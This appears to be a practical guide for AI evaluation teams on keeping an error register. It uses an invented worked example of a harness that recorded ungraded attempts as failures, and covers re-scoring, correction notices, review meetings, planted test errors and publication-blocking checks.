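A company can collect records for years without learning much from them. *Learning from Past Mistakes* (2026) describes a software firm that had used its defect records mainly to close individual issues. The records became useful for preventing defects only when somebody analysed them together, and the analysis depended on how precisely engineers had described causes and fixes.

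*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) describes a case closer to AI evaluation. An engineer saw a six-point swing on one benchmark and could think of three causes, ranging from a software bug to ordinary variation. The engineer reran the tests, got a normal result and sent out the report without finding the cause. The team lead had agreed to this, and the decision was in the log. The auditors accepted that the engineer understood the trade-off, but recommended giving unresolved issues explicit owners so that somebody returns to them.

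### What guidance for AI evaluators requires

Most guidance for AI evaluators covers how to design a sound evaluation or keep it independent, and is less useful to a team that has just found an error.

*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) introduced the Agentic Benchmark Checklist, which examines how a benchmark sets up its tasks and rewards success. The paper reports, among other faults, that TAU-bench counted empty responses as successful. But Liu points out that a benchmark can pass this checklist while its leaderboard contains every fault in Liu's audit, because those faults arose in the software that ran, logged and stored the tests.

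NIST's January 2026 draft, AI 800-2, covers choosing benchmarks, running them and reporting the results. A second NIST draft sets out a four-stage method for building customised assessments, according to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026). Both drafts are voluntary, so neither obliges anyone to record an error or follow it up. The NAAIMES guide, also voluntary, recommends documenting problems and sorting failures into categories so that evaluators can see patterns across runs. It doesn't recommend assigning an owner, setting a deadline or checking the fix later.

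The AI Evaluator Forum, a network of outside evaluators, published a standard and checklist called AEF-1 in December 2025, according to Transluce's *Governance*. AEF-1 covers the independence of evaluations, and the clauses that Bak-Coleman quotes and criticises in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026) concern control and conflicts of interest, not errors. In its open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), the forum asks AI companies to host several independent evaluators and let them be open about their methods and findings.

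ISO/IEC 17025, the standard for accredited laboratories, requires them to record errors and follow up on them. An evaluation team could adopt these requirements without seeking accreditation. Accreditation for AI evaluators is still mostly at the proposal stage, as in the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026). *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) proposes that a standards body define approved methods and reporting templates, but warns that a lucrative evaluation industry could reduce evaluations to streamlined checklists that lack scientific rigour.

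### An invented error and its register entry

Suppose a team tests two models on 100 tasks, with four attempts at each. On 26 January it reports that Model A passed 208 of 400 attempts, or 52%, and Model B passed 120, or 30%. The grader starts when a model calls a "submit" tool. Model A always calls it, but Model B often just announces that it has finished. The harness then stores a zero without running the grader, and this happens in 200 of Model B's attempts. (The fault resembles one that Liu found on a public leaderboard, but these figures are invented.)

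On 9 March, an evaluator reading transcripts for another project notices a correct answer in an attempt that the harness had recorded as a failure. The evaluator opens an entry in the register.

| Field | Who fills it in | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| Date, and how someone noticed | Finder | 9 March, from a correct answer with a score of zero |
| What happened | Finder | Harness stored zeros for attempts that never reached the grader |
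| Results known to be affected | Finder | Model B, published 26 January |
| Severity, actual and potential | Register keeper | Level 1 for both |
| Kind of error, and earlier entries of that kind | Register keeper | Missing grade counted as a failure; no earlier entries |
| Other results affected, and how the team searched | Owner | Two more, from a search of all 30 stored results |
| Correction | Owner | 30% changed to 52.5%, notice published 13 March |
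| Conditions that made the error likely | Meeting | A zero had two meanings, and all the models used to test the harness called "submit" |
| Whether anyone departed from procedure | Meeting | No |
| Corrective action, owner and deadline | Meeting | Block publication while any attempt lacks a grade; a named evaluator, by 30 March |
| Effectiveness check, date and checker | Someone other than the owner | Planted faults, 31 March |
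| Status | Register keeper | Open until the check succeeds |

The finder fills in only three fields, which should take about five minutes. In the similar process described in *AI Morbidity and Mortality* (2026), which adapts hospital case reviews to errors involving clinical AI, staff report the basic facts, and the review doesn't have to wait for a detailed technical reconstruction. The register keeper is one of the ten evaluators and spends perhaps two hours a week on the role.

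The team needs a short list of error types, because it can't count recurrences if two people would file the same error differently. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) sorts silent measurement failures into six classes. An engineer who saw only the definitions and the incident descriptions gave all 20 incidents in a test sample the same class as the author had. That is encouraging, but if the true rate of agreement were 86%, there would still be a 5% chance of 20 matches in 20. A team could run the same test on its own register once it has 20 entries.

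Severity determines how quickly the team has to act:

- **Level 1:** the error changes a published conclusion, damages evidence that the team can't recreate, or lets a model act outside its test environment. The team stops the affected work that day and warns readers within one working day.
- **Level 2:** the error changes a published number but not the conclusion, or affects somebody's decision. The team corrects it within ten working days.
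- **Level 3:** the error affects nothing outside the team. The keeper brings it to the next meeting.

The keeper also rates how severe the error could have been. If somebody had found the missing grades an hour before publication, the actual severity would have been level 3 but the potential severity level 1, so the near miss would get the same full review. The guide RCA2 recommends selecting hospital events this way. The specific levels and deadlines are a matter of judgement.

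An evaluator should open an entry in the error register after any change to a published number, any error caught in a final review, or any outside report of a fault. They should also open one when somebody reruns a batch because its result looked odd, even if the second result looks normal. Software can open an entry when a check stops a run or somebody overrides a check.

These triggers work only if a problem is detected, and many scoring errors produce no visible symptoms. Each month, the team should therefore pick one published result at random and have someone who didn't work on it recompute it from the raw logs. Liu found four faults by doing this with public records.

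### Re-scoring, searching and correcting

On 10 March the team adds a warning to its report. So far it knows only that Model B passed between 120 and 320 of its 400 attempts, which puts the true pass rate between 30% and 80%.

A tempting shortcut is to drop the ungraded attempts and report 120 out of 200, or 60%. This would be right only if the ungraded attempts were as successful as the graded ones, but Model B may have called "submit" more often when a task went well. The harness saved each attempt's final files, so the team can grade them with the original version of the grader. In this case 90 of the 200 pass, or 45%, and the corrected score is:

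(120 + 90) / 400 = 52.5%

Model A's 22-point lead disappears. Each score has a margin of error of 5 to 10 points, depending on how similar the four attempts at a task are, so the data don't show which model is better.

The team should also re-grade the 200 attempts that already had grades, because the re-scoring could introduce a new error. Liu ran this check on the airline leaderboard, and the re-run grader reproduced the stored score for all 1,951 graded records.

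The owner then calculates the share of graded attempts for every result in the archive, including those from setups nobody suspects. Anthropic's first search missed an incident because it left such runs out. The owner's search finds two more affected results among 30, one of them unpublished. For the other, the team had reported 164 passes out of 400, or 41%, but 28 attempts had no grade. Eight of those pass, which raises the score to 43%.

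The notice at the top of the January report can be short:

> We corrected this result on 13 March. Model B passed 52.5% of attempts, not 30%. The grader never ran on 200 of Model B's 400 attempts, and our software counted them as failures. We withdraw the claim that Model A did better.

The team keeps the old figure visible in the notice so that people who cited it can recognise it, and changes the version number of the results. Liu recommends also putting a machine-readable list of errors inside the dataset, because someone who downloaded the data earlier or copied a number from it won't see a notice on a web page. Copies downloaded before the correction will still lack the list, so the team should also write to anyone it knows to have used the data or the results.

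### The one-hour meeting

The team discusses the error at its next monthly meeting, on 17 March. The published result is correct by then, so the team can concentrate on the cause.

| Minutes | Item | Who leads it |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | Overdue actions and checks from earlier meetings | Register keeper |
| 5 | New entries, and any disagreement about severity | Register keeper |
| 25 | One case in depth, with a timeline and the conditions behind it | Presenter who wasn't involved |
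| 10 | Choice of action, owner, deadline and effectiveness check | Chair |
| 5 | Results of planted errors and the monthly recomputation | Register keeper |
| 5 | Checklist items about to expire | Owners of the items |

The meeting starts with actions agreed at earlier meetings because the best evidence about hospital conferences concerns follow-up, although most of it comes from single departments. Several studies also support using a standard format and a prepared presenter. The exact number of minutes for each agenda item is a matter of judgement.

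The review meeting has a rotating chair. The team lead attends because someone there must be able to free up time for the follow-up work, but doesn't chair, so that junior staff aren't admitting errors to the person who decides their pay. One participant is assigned to ask which other results could have the same fault.

Managers should not use error register entries in performance reviews. The firm in *Learning from Past Mistakes* gave engineers feedback on their own defects, and found that they accepted it only because the firm deliberately kept it separate from performance evaluation. Knowingly publishing a false score or hiding an error is different from making a mistake, and the team lead should deal with it outside the review meeting.

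At the meeting, the team decides to prevent missing grades by blocking publication while any attempt lacks one. It also decides to display the share of graded attempts, which helps readers outside the team. Somebody will probably suggest reminding everyone to read more transcripts instead, but that is a weak action by the VA's ranking.

### Rules and what supports them

The rules in the table below differ in how much evidence supports them. Where possible, software enforces them so that evaluators can't skip one by accident.

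| Rule | Enforcement | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| No score appears while an attempt lacks a grade | Software blocks publication | Liu's audit shows the need; the preference for blocking is a rule of thumb from safety engineering |
| No run with tools starts until the sandbox passes an isolation test | Software blocks the run | The 2026 cybersecurity incidents |
| An open level 1 entry stops new reports that rely on the same faulty part | Software blocks publication until somebody with authority releases it | Laboratory practice; little evidence on outcomes |
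| Every action has one owner and a date | Keeper reads out overdue actions, and the team lead reassigns or cancels any that miss two deadlines | Faster changes in one surgical department; the two-deadline limit is judgement |
| Nobody closes their own entry | Register requires a test record and a second name | Laboratory practice; little evidence on outcomes |
| Checklist items expire after six months | Software removes items that nobody renews | Studies of surgical teams ticking items they hadn't done; the period is judgement |
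| Reviewers face two planted errors each quarter | Keeper plants them and reports the results | Blind tests in forensic laboratories and errors planted in surgery; the number is judgement |

To implement the first rule, the owner changes the harness so that each attempt ends as "pass", "fail" or "ungraded". The harness also stops a run if two of the first 50 attempts go ungraded. If half of Model B's attempts went ungraded at random, its run would almost certainly have stopped within the first ten attempts. If 0.5% of attempts in healthy runs lose their grade for unrelated reasons, the harness would wrongly stop about 2.6% of those runs.

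Some attempts can never be graded, for example because a file is corrupt, so the team needs a way to override the block. Each override requires two names and a written reason, adds the number of missing grades to the published report and opens a register entry. If people override the block every week, the threshold is probably wrong, and the team should change it at the review meeting before overriding becomes routine.

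The checklist should contain only what software can't check, such as whether the tasks measure what the report claims. Ten items is a reasonable limit. Each item should have an owner and include the error it is meant to prevent.

The wording of checklist questions matters too. AEF-1's checklist includes a question about whether evaluation staff "simultaneously work for" the company they are evaluating or its direct competitors. Bak-Coleman reports that the answer given in an assessment of Anthropic was "No", although one evaluator was in talks with Anthropic about a job. The answer was correct, but the question did not cover a conflict of interest that a reader would want to know about. An item's owner should be allowed to renew it only after showing that it can catch the problem it exists for.

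A checklist item that has caught nothing in six months may still be useful, because the fault it guards against could be rare. The owner can test the item by planting that fault and seeing whether a colleague who works through the checklist finds it.

### When to close an entry

On 31 March, a colleague who didn't write the new check runs a scripted agent on 40 tasks. The agent produces correct answers but ends half of its attempts without calling "submit", which should make the harness stop the run. The colleague then crashes the grader in one trial and cuts its connection in another, because the check should also catch other ways of losing a grade. In each case, the colleague also tries to publish the partial results and confirms that the software blocks this.

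If everything works, the keeper closes the entry and sets a reminder to check for recurrences six months later. A new error of the same kind reopens the entry.

Waiting for recurrences is a much weaker test. If errors of some kind occur independently at an average rate of λ per year, the chance of seeing none in t years is:

P(none) = e^(−λt)

Suppose a kind of error used to occur twice a year and the fix does nothing. The chance of six months without a recurrence is e^(−1), or 37%. That chance is 14% for a year and 5% for 18 months, by which time the team may have replaced the evaluation harness.

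A clean half-year is still weak evidence for the fix. If the team initially thought the fix was equally likely to work perfectly or not at all, six clean months should raise its confidence in the fix from 50% to about 73%. But a fix that only halved the error rate would produce a clean half-year 61% of the time, so the team can't tell a partial fix from a complete one.

The keeper should also record how many runs took place, since a period with few recorded errors means little if the team spent it writing reports instead of running evaluations. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), a public collection of AI agent failures, can't be used to calculate failure rates because public reports don't show how often agents ran without trouble. An evaluation team can get this number from its own logs.

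Planted faults have a different weakness. They test only for errors somebody thought of. The monthly random recomputation partly makes up for this, because the person doing it isn't looking for a particular fault.

### Planting errors for the reviewers

Before publication, a colleague usually reviews the draft report and its data. To find out what these reviews miss, the keeper sometimes inserts an error into a copy of a draft, such as two swapped model names or a margin of error calculated as if repeated attempts were independent. Everyone knows this happens, but not when. The keeper keeps a sealed list of these errors, and the publication script uses only the clean original, so the inserted errors can't reach readers.

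Experiments on AI reviewers of scientific papers suggest how to plant good test errors in a draft. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026) describes a benchmark with 100 errors inserted into psychology papers, ten in each. The first errors were so basic that AI models found them at once. Making harder ones often meant deleting important information that a careful reviewer should notice is missing, rather than adding a mistake. In a draft evaluation, the register's keeper could delete the sentence that gives the number of excluded attempts.

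An obvious error may also distract reviewers from a subtle one. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) planted four errors in each copy of a paper, then compared how often AI reviewers caught errors that appeared alongside a blatant one with how often they caught errors that appeared only with milder ones. The detection rate was 4.9 percentage points lower alongside a blatant error, but the plausible range ran from 11.8 points lower to 1.2 points higher. The effect may be zero, and human reviewers may behave differently. A team can avoid this possible distraction by planting only one error per draft.

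Eight planted errors a year are too few to measure a reviewer's skill. If reviewers catch six, their true detection rate could be from about 35% to 97%. The team should use the results to find kinds of error that reviews miss and automate checks for them, not to rank colleagues. It should also count false alarms in drafts without planted errors, because a reviewer who objects to everything would catch every planted error but waste a lot of time.

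### Cost, speed, law, secrecy and AI-written reviews

A small team should have time for all this. For a team of ten, twelve meetings take 120 hours a year, the keeper's work about 100, building automatic checks perhaps another 100, and the recomputations and planted errors about 70. That adds up to 390 hours, or 2.3% of the team's year if each person works 1,700 hours. This excludes the time needed to fix the errors, which the team would have to spend anyway.

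This process would take up a larger share of a three-person team's time. The team could keep the register and the publication block, which need little upkeep once set up, and discuss entries for 20 minutes in a meeting it already holds. AISI lists as an open question what evaluators with limited money, people and time should prioritise, and no study settles whether an hour on the register is more valuable than an hour on the evaluation itself.

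Methods also change quickly. In 2025, NIST outlined a future standard for testing AI and avoided detailed prescriptions for this reason. Rules about results last longer than rules about particular software. For example, a team can still count how many attempts started and how many were graded after it rewrites its harness. Expiry dates remove checklist items that no longer fit, and the planted-fault tests can run automatically after each new release.

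Legal exposure is harder to deal with, because an opposing lawyer could use a candid list of errors in a dispute with a client or an AI company. The US laws that protect hospital case conferences were written for health care, and an evaluation team shouldn't assume it has similar protection. It should get legal advice before a dispute arises, record facts rather than guesses about who was at fault, and never delete entries once a dispute is likely. These steps reduce the risk but don't remove it. However, the faulty results are in the logs even if no one records them in a register, and a team that knowingly leaves a wrong number in public may be in a worse position than one that corrected it promptly.

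Commercial secrecy limits what the team can publish about an error, but it seldom prevents the team from correcting a number that is already public. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) argues that the company can't share all its safety information because some is commercially sensitive or could help malicious people. The team can keep the full register entry private and publish the old score, the new score and the kind of fault. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, guidance for evaluators from Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada, recommends as much transparency as possible by default. An outside evaluator should secure the right to publish corrections in its contract before the work starts, because a company that dislikes the corrected score has a reason to object later.

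AI tools can now write a plausible review in a minute, so a team could easily fill its register with well-written causes and actions that nobody has thought about. But the software firm found AI useful for classifying and summarising defects as long as experts treated its output as a suggestion to check. *AI Morbidity and Mortality* also allows AI to assist but leaves the final classification and the choice of actions to people.

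An evaluation team could use AI to search the archive, draft the timeline and suggest similar entries. Using two different models should help, because *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* found that models differ surprisingly in which errors they catch. All of them may still miss some kinds of error. The NAAIMES guide advises evaluators to compare AI-based scanners with human judgements on a representative sample. The owner should personally write the cause and the corrective action, and answer questions about them at the meeting. In the case of the six-point swing, the auditors learned more by asking the engineer "Which cause was it?" than they could have from the finished report.
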